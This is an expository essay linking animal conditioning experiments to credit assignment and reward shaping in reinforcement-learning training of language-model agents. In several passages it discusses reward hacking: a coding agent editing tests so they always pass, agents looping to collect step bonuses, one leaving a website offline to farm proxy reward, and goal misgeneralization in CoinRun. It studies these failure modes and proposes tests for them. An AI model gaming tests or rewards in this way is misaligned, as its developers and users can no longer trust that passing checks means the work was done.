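There is even less evidence about the strange phrases in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* suspects the model's writing drifted because nothing discouraged it. The words might also help the model in some way that readers can't see.

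Experiments thus support the prediction that trained models keep unnecessary steps. It is still an inference that these steps arise by accidental reinforcement, as Skinner thought his pigeons' habits did. Researchers could test this by training the same model several times with different random seeds. If chance is responsible, the useless habits should differ from run to run, as they did from bird to bird in Skinner's report, whereas habits that come from pretraining should be much the same across runs.

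### Asking the model again once it knows the outcome

HCAPO, a method Tan and colleagues proposed in 2026, credits each turn separately. After a successful attempt, it adds the outcome to the prompt and has the same model calculate the probability of each action it took. Actions that are more probable than the average for that attempt get up to 20% more credit, and less probable ones get up to 20% less. The method standardizes these credits and adds them to the GRPO advantage, but discards negative corrections in successful attempts.

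Tan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Success rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4% with HCAPO on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Attempts on WebShop also shortened from 7.8 steps to about 5.8. HCAPO discounts rewards by 5% per step, so some of this shortening may come from the discount rather than from hindsight.

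HCAPO can reward superstitions. In theory, hindsight credit compares how likely an action is given success with how likely it is in general, so a habit that appears in every attempt earns nothing extra. HCAPO instead compares the action's probability with those of the other actions in the same attempt, so a useless step that the model always takes will look very probable and can earn extra credit.

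### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid this problem by calculating the comparison from success rates. If each action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | next state) / P(success | state)

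The left side is defined in hindsight, given that the attempt succeeded, and the right side is a ratio of two state values. GraphHCA estimates these values by merging identical states from all the attempts in a group and working backward from the successes and failures. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio, standardizes it across all the actions taken from the same state, and uses the result as the step's credit.

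For example, the coding agent might make eight attempts. It opens the right file in four and succeeds in two of those. In the other four, it opens the wrong file and fails. The chance of success is 0.25 at the bug report and 0.5 once the right file is open, so the ratio for opening the right file is 2. The left side is also 2 because the agent opened the right file in every successful attempt but in only half of all attempts.

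| Action | GRPO advantage | Turn credit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the right file, attempt succeeds | 1.73 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Opens the right file, attempt fails | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Opens the wrong file, attempt fails | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 |

GRPO penalizes the correct search in the two attempts with a botched edit, and GraphHCA turns this penalty into a small reward.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 73.4% to 96.9% on ALFWorld and from 75.4% to 82.4% on WebShop. Zhu and colleagues had to add a discount because merging identical states hides how long the agent took to reach them, so detours would otherwise not be penalized. The method also needs attempts that pass through the same states. Such overlap is common in a simulated house, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it can be rare in open-ended tasks. For example, two coding agents that have edited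 a file differently are no longer in the same state.

### Following a changing estimate of success

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) gives each turn credit according to how much it changes an estimate of success. The estimate starts at the group's success rate. After each turn, the model calculates the probability of its action with and without a hint that describes useful subgoals for the task. If the hint makes the action more probable, the estimate rises.

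The same evidence raises the estimated chance of success by less when that chance is already high. Starting from 50%, one unit of evidence raises the estimate to 73%, and a second raises it only to 88%. The method uses these changes to distribute the GRPO advantage over the turns. They can make a turn's advantage larger or smaller but never reverse its sign, so a good turn in a failed attempt gets a smaller penalty but no reward.

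On ALFWorld, success rose from 75.0% with GRPO to 84.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 81.2% to 89.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. But GRPO didn't use the hints. The best rival method that used them in training reached 88.4% with the larger model, so most of the larger model's gain may come from the hints rather than the changing estimate. When Li used the difference between the two probabilities directly, without accumulating it into an estimate, success fell to 82.8%.

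### Letting the model name its important turns

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model summarize its work and cite the turns that gave it critical evidence. Because a model could cite every turn, the method compares its citations with those from other attempts at the same question. A turn gets extra credit if only successful attempts cite similar turns, and a larger penalty if only failed attempts do. If both kinds of attempt cite similar turns, a turn in a successful attempt gets no more than the ordinary advantage.

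The models were trained to answer questions that require many searches of a fixed collection of documents, using the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. The method beat the strongest rival training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute to the outcome independently, an assumption Minsky criticized in Friedberg's program-writing machine. But the value of one turn may depend on a later one. A search for a person's birthplace, for example, may be worthless unless the agent then searches for that place.

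### How far to trust the gains

The results from different papers are hard to compare because their GRPO baselines differ, even for models of the same size on the same task:

| Method | Task | Model size | GRPO | With turn credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| AgentOPSD | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 81.2% | 89.1% |
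| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | 7 billion | 75.4% | 82.4% |

On WebShop, Zhu and colleagues got a better result from plain GRPO than Tan and colleagues got from HCAPO. The ALFWorld gains are more convincing, since HCAPO and GraphHCA scored well above all three baselines. But other methods that credit individual turns also did well there. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from shared states, reached 90.8% in Tan and colleagues' comparison, almost the same as HCAPO. Crediting turns individually seems to matter more than how the credit is calculated.

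PPO, which uses an ordinary critic, did not bring the same benefit. In the same comparison, it reached 80.4% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly above GRPO, but only 54.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where GRPO reached 72.8%. So a critic, which is a counterpart of conditioned reinforcement, helps only if its value estimates are good enough.

### Conditioned reinforcement or looking back

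GraphHCA comes closest to conditioned reinforcement. A state gains value because success follows it, and reaching that state then strengthens the action that led there, even in an attempt that fails. But the values exist only in the training program, which recalculates them for each group of attempts, whereas the light in the rat's chamber keeps its value from one day to the next.

In AgentOPSD, a rise in the estimate works partly like a conditioned reinforcer. Li compares the rise to the TD error, and, like that error, it shrinks as success becomes more certain. But the rise can't strengthen anything unless the final outcome is good, whereas a rat will press a new lever for the light alone.

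HCAPO and Self-Credit look back from the result, as ANCCR does, but neither stores a lasting record of what usually precedes reward. The equation behind GraphHCA shows that looking back from success and looking ahead from each state give the same credit when the probabilities are accurate and the environment is predictable, so the two approaches are less distinct than the debate about animals suggests. They differ in what they have to estimate, and so in the mistakes they make with limited experience.

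### Better goals or faster learning

GraphHCA learned faster than GRPO, reaching GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps. The higher final scores may also partly reflect faster learning, because Tan et al. and Zhu et al. stopped training after 150 updates on these tasks, and GRPO might have continued to improve. HCAPO did change the agent's behavior by shortening its attempts, but taking a shorter route to the same purchase doesn't show that the agent has a different goal.

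None of the four papers tested what its agents pursue. Based on the arithmetic, more accurate credit would probably remove some proxy goals and strengthen others. For example, a confident summary that never affects the tests wouldn't raise the chance of success. If each turn were credited accurately, the summary would get no credit and would be less likely to become a habit by chance.

Editing the tests is different because it does make them pass. If the coding agent has a 50% chance of success and then edits the tests so they always pass, GraphHCA gives that step the same credit as a correct repair. GRPO would spread the credit over the whole attempt, but turn credit would concentrate it on the cheating step, so the agent might learn to cheat sooner. This is an inference from how the methods work. Researchers could check it by training two copies of an agent to the same success rate, one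 with uniform credit and one with turn credit, and then giving both a task in which a faulty test rejects the correct fix.

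## Whether intermediate goals outlast the reward that created them

Even with more accurate credit assignment, we don't know what the coding agent would do if passing tests stopped mattering. Experimenters can test a similar question in rats by making the food cause illness. If a rat pulls the cord only because the light leads to food, it should lose interest in the light once the food makes it ill. If it has come to value the light itself, it should keep pulling.

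### The devaluation test

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later it eats the same pellets with no lever present, and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they have no reason to avoid the pellets. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it brings no food.

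If the rats with the food aversion press less than the controls, they must remember what pressing used to bring. Psychologists call such pressing a *goal-directed action*. If both groups press equally often, the pressing is a *habit*, which the situation triggers even though the rat would refuse the pellet.

The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test. Otherwise even a rat with no memory of what the lever produced would slow down, because something unpleasant would follow each press. Feedback from the food changed the result in an experiment by Bernard Balleine, which Rigoli (2025) recounts in *On the origin of the reward function*. Hungry rats learned to press for food, and Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. Without food in the test, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. When pressing did produce food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had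 only eaten this food when hungry, so they had to learn that it was worth little to them when full.

### What TD learning and planning predict

Suppose that all three states in the coding agent's chain have reached a value of 1, without discounting. The trainer now repeatedly starts the agent with the file already edited and gives no reward for passing the tests. The edited file's value falls to 0, but the agent never visits the earlier states, so one-step TD learning leaves them alone. They change only when the agent runs the whole task again, here with a learning rate of 0.5:

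| Full runs since the last step was retrained | Bug report | File open | File edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

In a test without further learning, the agent would stay in the top row and search for the file as readily as before, even though the search no longer leads to anything of value.

A planning agent would adjust at once, because it stores where each action leads and what the final outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses. If passing the tests becomes worth 0, searching for the file also becomes worth 0 before the agent takes a step. But the agent has to know the whole route and have learned that the outcome's value has changed.

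*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) describes a common view that goal-directed action corresponds to planning, and habit to TD learning without a model of the world. On that view, a devaluation test shows whether goal-directed action or habit is in control.

### A light that kept its value

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, combined devaluation with the new-response test. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride. When they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, the rats still worked for it.

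This result is hard to explain if the cue only signals food, because these rats had no reason to look for a drink that had made them sick. K. A. Burke and colleagues (not the group that varied the time between rewards for mice) later supported the finding. They also damaged the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and found that it mattered when a cue was a means to food but not when the rats sought the cue for itself.

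Rigoli concludes that such cues have become ends in themselves. In this account, an animal plans by valuing each outcome it can foresee, and conditioning can make the cue one of the outcomes it values. This could have evolved because planning all the way to food takes too much computation. Someone who treats money as valuable in itself doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy.

TD learning suggests a more modest interpretation, in which the cue's value may have been an out-of-date estimate rather than a sign that the cue had become an end in itself. The rats became ill without the cue present, so nothing had lowered its value. If it was an estimate, it should fall with further experience, as the cue keeps appearing without anything good after it. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers do stop motivating animals under these conditions. They might keep their value in other places,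 as some extinguished responses do, but that is untested.

The distinction may matter less for a language model with fixed parameters, because it could act on an outdated value for as long as people use the model. This is an inference, and it assumes that the model doesn't work out from its instructions that the value is wrong.

### A tone two steps from food

In an experiment on second-order conditioning, Rescorla first taught animals that a visual cue preceded food. He then played a tone before the visual cue, without any food, until the animals responded to the tone too. After he devalued the food, they no longer responded to the visual cue but still responded to the tone.

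Neither one-step TD learning nor planning explains both results by itself. TD learning explains why the animals kept responding to the tone. The tone gained its value from the visual cue, and making the food unattractive didn't change that value. But TD learning also predicts that the animals should have kept responding to the visual cue, and they didn't. Planning explains why they stopped, but an animal that could plan from the tone to the visual cue and on to the food should have stopped responding to the tone as well.

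Rigoli proposes that the visual cue is both a means and an end, while the tone is only an end. This would also reconcile Rescorla's result with that of Parkinson and colleagues, who found that a cue could still reinforce a new response. However, Rescorla measured how animals reacted to a signal, while Parkinson and colleagues measured whether animals would work to produce one.

Rigoli acknowledges that researchers have not tested whether a second-order cue can still reinforce behavior after its food has been devalued. The earlier finding that rats pressed little for a "preconditioned" cue doesn't settle this, because neither cue had any value to transfer when the rats learned the link between them.

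Experiments with electric shock show a similar separation. Rats learned to fear a signal that preceded shock, and then a second signal that preceded the first. The experimenters then presented the first signal without shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second.

If this pattern carried over to trained agents, the intermediate goals furthest from reward would be the most likely to outlast it. The coding agent might stop trying to pass tests but still try to find the right file. This is only an inference so far, and the main animal evidence for it comes from reactions to signals rather than from sequences of actions.

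### Spoiling the end of a two-response chain

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, or to do the two in the opposite order. After 15 sessions with water and one in which responding brought nothing, the rats had one 30-minute session with sugar water. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterward, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water.

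In a test the next day without any liquid, the rats injected immediately made the second response less often than the others but the first response just as often. When the experimenters later let the rats earn sugar water again, both responses became less frequent.

This is one of the results that seemed to support chaining, in which a loss of value reaches the early steps last, but a further experiment complicates that interpretation. The experimenters gave 16 new rats the same training and injected all of them immediately. The next day, they removed the lever and the chain from the chambers and gave half of the rats small servings of the sugar water and the others plain water. In the test that followed, the rats given sugar water made the *first* response less often than the other rats, but made the second no less often.

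One-step TD learning does not easily explain this result, because the rats had not run the sequence since the injection. The first response seems to have depended on a memory of the sugar water, and the rats learned how much they disliked the sugar water only when they tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a separate process, based on signals for food, drives the last response and is affected by the illness immediately.

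An early step can therefore persist because the animal hasn't yet learned that the outcome has changed. Similarly, a coding agent that keeps trying to pass tests after the developers have stopped caring about them may not know about the change, or may not have connected it with the task.

### Making the second response useless

Other researchers have left the food unchanged and made the last response stop producing it. In Thrailkill and Bouton's *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors* (2015), a light was the rat's cue to make the first response. On average, one in four of these responses turned on a second light. While that light was on, an average of one in four responses of a different kind produced a food pellet. Half of the rats pressed a lever first and pulled a chain second, and the others did the reverse.

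The experimenters then presented the second light 30 times a session for four sessions, without food. The groups differed in what they could do during these sessions. Afterward, the experimenters tested the first response on its own, so that it never led to the second light or to food:

| Experience with the second light | Rats | First response in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could make both responses | 8 | Weaker |
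| Could make only the second response | 8 | Weakened faster during the test |
| Could make neither response | 7 | No lower overall than in untreated rats |
| None | 8 | Comparison group |

Seeing the light go unrewarded was not enough. The rats had to make the second response and get nothing for it.

In a second experiment, 32 rats learned two sequences that earned the same pellets. Each sequence started with a different lever and ended with a different second response, either pulling a chain or poking into a hole. One group then had three sessions in which one of the second responses no longer worked. These rats pressed that sequence's lever less, but their pressing on the other lever did not differ from that of untreated rats.

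This result counts against Ghirlanda and colleagues' explanation for similar findings, which is that the rats also make the first response during extinction and get nothing for it. Here the experimenters had removed both levers from the chamber, so the rats couldn't make that response. A general loss of interest in pellets can't explain the result either, since it would have affected responses on both levers. One-step chaining predicts no change, because the first response had never led to a second step that failed. Thrailkill and Bouton infer that the rats had linked each first response directly to the response that followed it.

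The lights may still matter under some conditions. In *Renewal in a heterogeneous behavior chain*, Steinfeld, Alcalá and colleagues (2019) presented the first light when the rats could not respond, and this unexpectedly weakened the first response.

With enough training, an intermediate step can persist after the step it leads to is no longer useful. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, found that after moderate training, rats made the first response less often once the second stopped working. After extended training, the first response did not decline.

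People showed the same change only when they had learned a single sequence. When they had learned three, their first responses still fell after extended training. Language-model agents usually train on many different tasks, so by analogy their early steps might still depend on what they lead to. This inference is weak because it rests on two experiments with people, who learn very differently from these agents.

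### How firmly habits hold

Practice doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton reports that rats free to press a lever throughout a session can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In another experiment, pressing could earn a pellet only during a 30-second tone, and about half of the tones passed without one. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the experimenters devalued the food, so pressing had not become a habit. A habit did form when every tone brought at least one pellet.

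Bouton explains the rat result by proposing that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can predict the outcome. GRPO has no equivalent of this attention, so the rat result gives little reason to expect uncertain rewards to keep a coding agent goal-directed.

Habits can also revert to goal-directed behavior. In one experiment, rats that had formed a habit pressed less for the devalued food after an unexpected meal of a different kind of pellet shortly before the test. In other experiments, rats pressed out of habit in the chamber where they had practiced but adjusted to the devaluation in an unfamiliar one. The habit had evidently not erased what the rats knew about the food.

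An intermediate step could also persist because an animal chooses the whole sequence for the food and carries it out as a unit, without valuing the step itself. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues that is consistent with this. Rats sometimes pressed a lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed. Devaluing the food reduced pressing overall, but it reduced the press-and-approach sequence less than it reduced pressing alone. A coding agent might similarly run the tests after every edit because editing and testing have become one routine, rather than because it values passing them.

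### Rats that go to the lever

The results also vary between rats. In *sign-tracking* experiments, a lever slides into the chamber for a few seconds before food arrives, and the food comes whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, wait at the food cup. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and handle it. Sign-trackers will also work harder than goal-trackers to get such a cue.

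Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, trained 48 rats with 25 lever presentations a day. After five sessions, and again after 17, they let the rats fill up on either the training pellets or ordinary chow and then presented the lever ten times without food. They gave another 38 rats the extended training, then paired the pellets with illness for half of them.

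| Rats | Full of pellets, limited training | Full of pellets, extended training | Pellets paired with illness, extended training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-trackers | Responded less | Responded less | Responded less (tested together with intermediate rats) |
| Sign-trackers | No change | Responded less | No change |

Longer training made the sign-trackers more sensitive to being full, the reverse of what usually happens with lever pressing. Keefer and colleagues point out that a full rat feels full during the test, whereas a rat that became ill days earlier in its home cage has to infer that the pellets are now bad. The sign-trackers seemed able to use the feeling of fullness but unable to make that inference. Earlier studies disagree, and some found that sign-tracking decreased after both kinds of devaluation.

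The sign-trackers were attached to a useless lever, much as the raccoon was to the token it wouldn't give up. But other rats went through the same procedure without becoming attached to the lever, so a training record may not be enough to predict which cues will stay attractive. Whether copies of a language model trained in the same way would differ like this is an open question.

### The coin at the end of the level

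The best-known test of a related question in artificial agents used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

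This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The agent still dodged obstacles competently. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the agent was never rewarded for one without the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that a little variety in the coin's position during training was enough to prevent it. When the coin was placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent could later find coins anywhere.

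An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so the raw success rate can overstate how much the agent pursues the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better because it was more skilled at avoiding lava and monsters, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. In the 2021 experiment, agents showed some attraction to the coin, missing it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

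These experiments support the prediction that an agent can pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, at least in a small network that plays one game. They don't show whether an intermediate goal outlasts its reward, because reaching the end of the level was not a step toward the coin, and the coin never stopped earning reward. It is also unclear whether the agent had the goal of reaching the end or only a habit of moving right.

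A real devaluation test in CoinRun would need to devalue the coin outside the original levels, just as the rat's food is devalued in its home cage. The experimenter could put the trained agent in a small room with a coin that brought a penalty, until the agent learned to avoid it. The experimenter would then return the agent to the original levels, with no further learning, and see whether it still ran right.

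### A devaluation test for a coding agent

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no true devaluation test on a language-model agent, although one may exist. The animal experiments suggest how to design one.

Suppose the coding agent trains on two kinds of project. In one, it has to run a command that issues a green certificate before it submits its repair, and in the other it needs a blue certificate. The certificates have no other use. Even a correct repair earns no reward without the right certificate, so the agent learns to get the one each project requires.

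The trainer then devalues only the green certificate, in short runs that start with the repair finished and the certificate issued. The agent only chooses whether to attach the certificate. Attaching it now earns 0, and leaving it out earns 1. Leaving it out has to earn a reward because GRPO, unlike TD learning, can't learn from the loss of a reward alone.

For the test, the experimenter freezes the model's parameters and gives the model full tasks of both kinds, with instructions that don't require a certificate. The experimenter also withholds the results after each submission, because a language model can learn from what it reads during a run even when its parameters are frozen. The blue certificate is the control, like the untouched sequence in Thrailkill and Bouton's second experiment. If the model fetches green certificates less often than blue ones, the early step of fetching a certificate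 depended on what it led to.

If it fetches both equally often, there are several possible reasons. The experimenter could state in the prompt, as a fact rather than an instruction, that projects no longer use green certificates, much as Balleine and colleagues let their rats taste the sugar water again. The experimenter could also replace the old command with an unfamiliar one that issues the same certificate, like Parkinson and colleagues' new lever.

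| Why the agent fetched green certificates | With the old command, after reading that they are useless | With an unfamiliar command, after reading that they are useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It hadn't connected the change with the early step | Stops | Doesn't use it |
| Habit | Continues | Doesn't use it |
| The certificate has become an end | Continues | Uses it |

These predictions are inferences from the animal research. Changing the network's parameters to devalue the certificate could also affect the earlier steps directly, because the same network produces every step. If an agent trained to leave out the green certificate then fetched fewer certificates of both colors, the experimenter would have to compare it with a copy trained on an unrelated choice for the same number of updates.

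## What happens when intermediate steps are rewarded directly

The raccoon that hoarded its token was one of many animals that baffled their trainers. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) report that the raccoon did even worse with two coins, which it rubbed together for minutes at a time and dipped into the box without letting go. They also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually with food after every four or five coins. The pigs worked eagerly at first, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually they took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. A pig could become so slow that it didn't earn enough food in a day, and making it hungrier didn't help.

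Some chickens learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat at a ball, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage that had kept the birds off the field, the birds chased and pecked the ball, although they had never been able to touch it before.

These animals lost food by playing with something that food usually followed. An agent that collects a bonus for an intermediate step instead of finishing its task is only partly similar, because nobody rewarded the animals for playing. The Brelands at first fed the raccoon for picking up a coin, but they never fed it for rubbing one, and the rubbing got worse without any reward. They called the pattern "instinctive drift" because raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs. An artificial agent may linger at an intermediate step simply because its trainer rewards it for doing so.

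### A prediction of reward and a reward

If the coding agent reopens a file it already has open, its critic's estimate doesn't rise, so the TD error doesn't strengthen the repetition.

Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent opens the right file. With γ at 0.9, reopening it forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1. Editing the file and passing the tests is worth only 0.9, even if the edit is certain to work, because the reward comes one step later. The best policy is therefore to keep reopening the file and never repair the bug. The bonus keeps its effect for as long as the trainer gives it, unlike a light that no longer leads to food, which eventually loses its value.

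A time limit changes the problem but doesn't remove it. If the coding agent has 64 turns left and rewards aren't discounted, it can earn 6.2 by opening the file 62 times, then 1 more by editing and testing in the last two turns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that bonuses an agent can collect on every step can favor longer runs or a delayed finish.

Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change what the agent prefers. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the agent can either read the file first and succeed 60% of the time or apply a standard patch and succeed 80% of the time. A single bonus of 0.3 for opening the file raises the expected reward for reading to 0.9, compared with 0.8 for patching, so the agent should choose the less reliable method.

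In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

### Charging for steps backward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the trainer gives each state a *potential*, Φ (phi), which is a number that can reflect how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

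F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the bonus is the TD error without the reward term, using the trainer's potentials in place of learned values. The agent gets a bonus for moving to a better state and loses that bonus if it goes back.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on this work, gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions in a row lead to a goal worth 100, and every other move costs 1. The trainer could pay 3 for each step forward, or give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. One step forward and one step back then earn the following, without discounting:

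| Bonus | Step forward | Step back | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains 1 from each loop and can eventually earn more than 100 without ever reaching the goal. With potentials, each loop changes the agent's total reward by the same amount as it did before any bonus was added. On any route, the agent gains the potential of each state along the way when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain.

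Shaping can reward an agent for stopping early if the final state keeps a positive potential. Suppose the coding agent's potentials are 0 at the bug report, 0.3 with the right file open and 0.6 after an edit. An agent that stopped after a useless edit would keep 0.6. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, states the guarantee for potentials that are always 0 at the end of a run. The agent then loses the 0.6 if it stops early and earns 1 in total if it passes the tests, as it would without shaping. The experiments in *HarnessMDP* use no step bonuses and reward only the quality of the final result.

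Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy score highest in some task. To rule this out, the trainer needs to know more about the task.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because it leaves the learner with almost nothing to work out. Trainers rarely know this value, but they can estimate it. Ng and colleagues estimated it for a task much like a behavior chain, in which an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. They assumed that each flag completed a fifth of the work. If the whole route takes about 20 moves, each flag raises the potential by about 4.

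### A head start in predicting reward

Potential-based shaping is also exactly equivalent to changing the values a learner starts with. Suppose one learner starts with all its values at 0 and gets a shaping bonus of 0.3 for reaching the open file. Its first error is 0.3 + 0 − 0 = 0.3. Another learner gets no bonus but starts out valuing the open file at 0.3, so its first error is also 0 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

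Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that two such Q-learning programs make identical updates throughout training if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between action values, as with softmax. The result extends to SARSA and other TD methods, including those with eligibility traces.

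A potential-based bonus therefore amounts to giving the learner initial predictions of reward, like training a rat that already values the light. A plain bonus for being in a state is more like putting food there. The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the learner finds it, and Wiewiora warns that a poor choice of potentials can make learning very slow.

This kind of shaping may have no effect on GRPO, which uses only the total reward of each attempt. If every attempt starts from the same bug report and ends with a potential of 0, the bonuses add the same amount to each total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) relies on the same cancellation but keeps the potential of the finished response, so the bonuses reduce to a single score for the reasoning as a whole. That score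 differs between attempts, so the trainer has to keep it from outweighing correctness. *PGPO* (2026) instead uses differences in potential to credit individual steps, and estimates the potentials from attempts that pass through the same state.

### Treating a means as an end

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a state with better prospects. Rewarding the agent for *being* in such a state can cause serious trouble, even if the reward is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025; AAAI 2026 proceedings) proves this with an example that has only three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

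To make the example concrete, suppose the coding agent maintains a website and has to take it offline to repair a fault:

| State | On the website | True reward per step | What "move" does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | Looking for a fault | 0 | Leads to the middle state with a small probability, ε |
| Instrumental goal (the middle state) | Site offline for repair | −1 | Leads to the terminal goal |
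| Terminal goal | Fault repaired | M, a large number | Leads back to the common state |

The agent can also stay in the common state or the middle state for as long as it likes. It should always move, which earns an average of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the agent spends about 100 steps looking for a fault, one step offline and one step at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

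Suppose the trainer knows that taking the site offline is a step toward a repair, and so gives that step a reward of 1 instead of −1. This mistaken reward function is a *proxy reward*.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete the cycle | 21/102, or about 0.21 | 19/102, or about 0.19 |
| Stay in the middle state | 1 | −1 |

Leaving the site offline forever earns almost five times as much proxy reward as repairing it, even though it is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The terminal goal still gives 20 times as much reward as the middle state, but the agent can reach it only about once every 102 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the middle state would also make staying offline score higher than repairing the site.

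Marklund and colleagues define conflation of reward and value by a formula. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value of a state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward, and β is the degree of conflation. At 0, β would give the true reward, and at 1 it gives pure value. In the website example, the middle state's value is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, so even a small β turns its reward of −1 into a positive number. A β of about 0.06 is enough to make staying there the best policy, and the proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.1.

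Their theorem generalizes this to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If M is large enough and ε small enough, the policy that maximizes the proxy gets a true average of −1. The proof uses an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3. For a β of 0.1, M is then above 900, although a much smaller M is enough in the website example.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, so it shows that a slight error can be disastrous but not how often that happens. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can remain in a promising state that brings little true reward. They leave a general theorem to future work and note that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

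Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem, since an agent that stays put doesn't raise its potential. Rewarding each action by its advantage under the best policy also keeps that policy the best in theory. But W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this advantage.

### How people's choices blur the two

Trainers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. The program assumes that people choose by the total reward within each clip, so that

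P(first clip chosen) = σ(reward in first clip − reward in second clip)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices.

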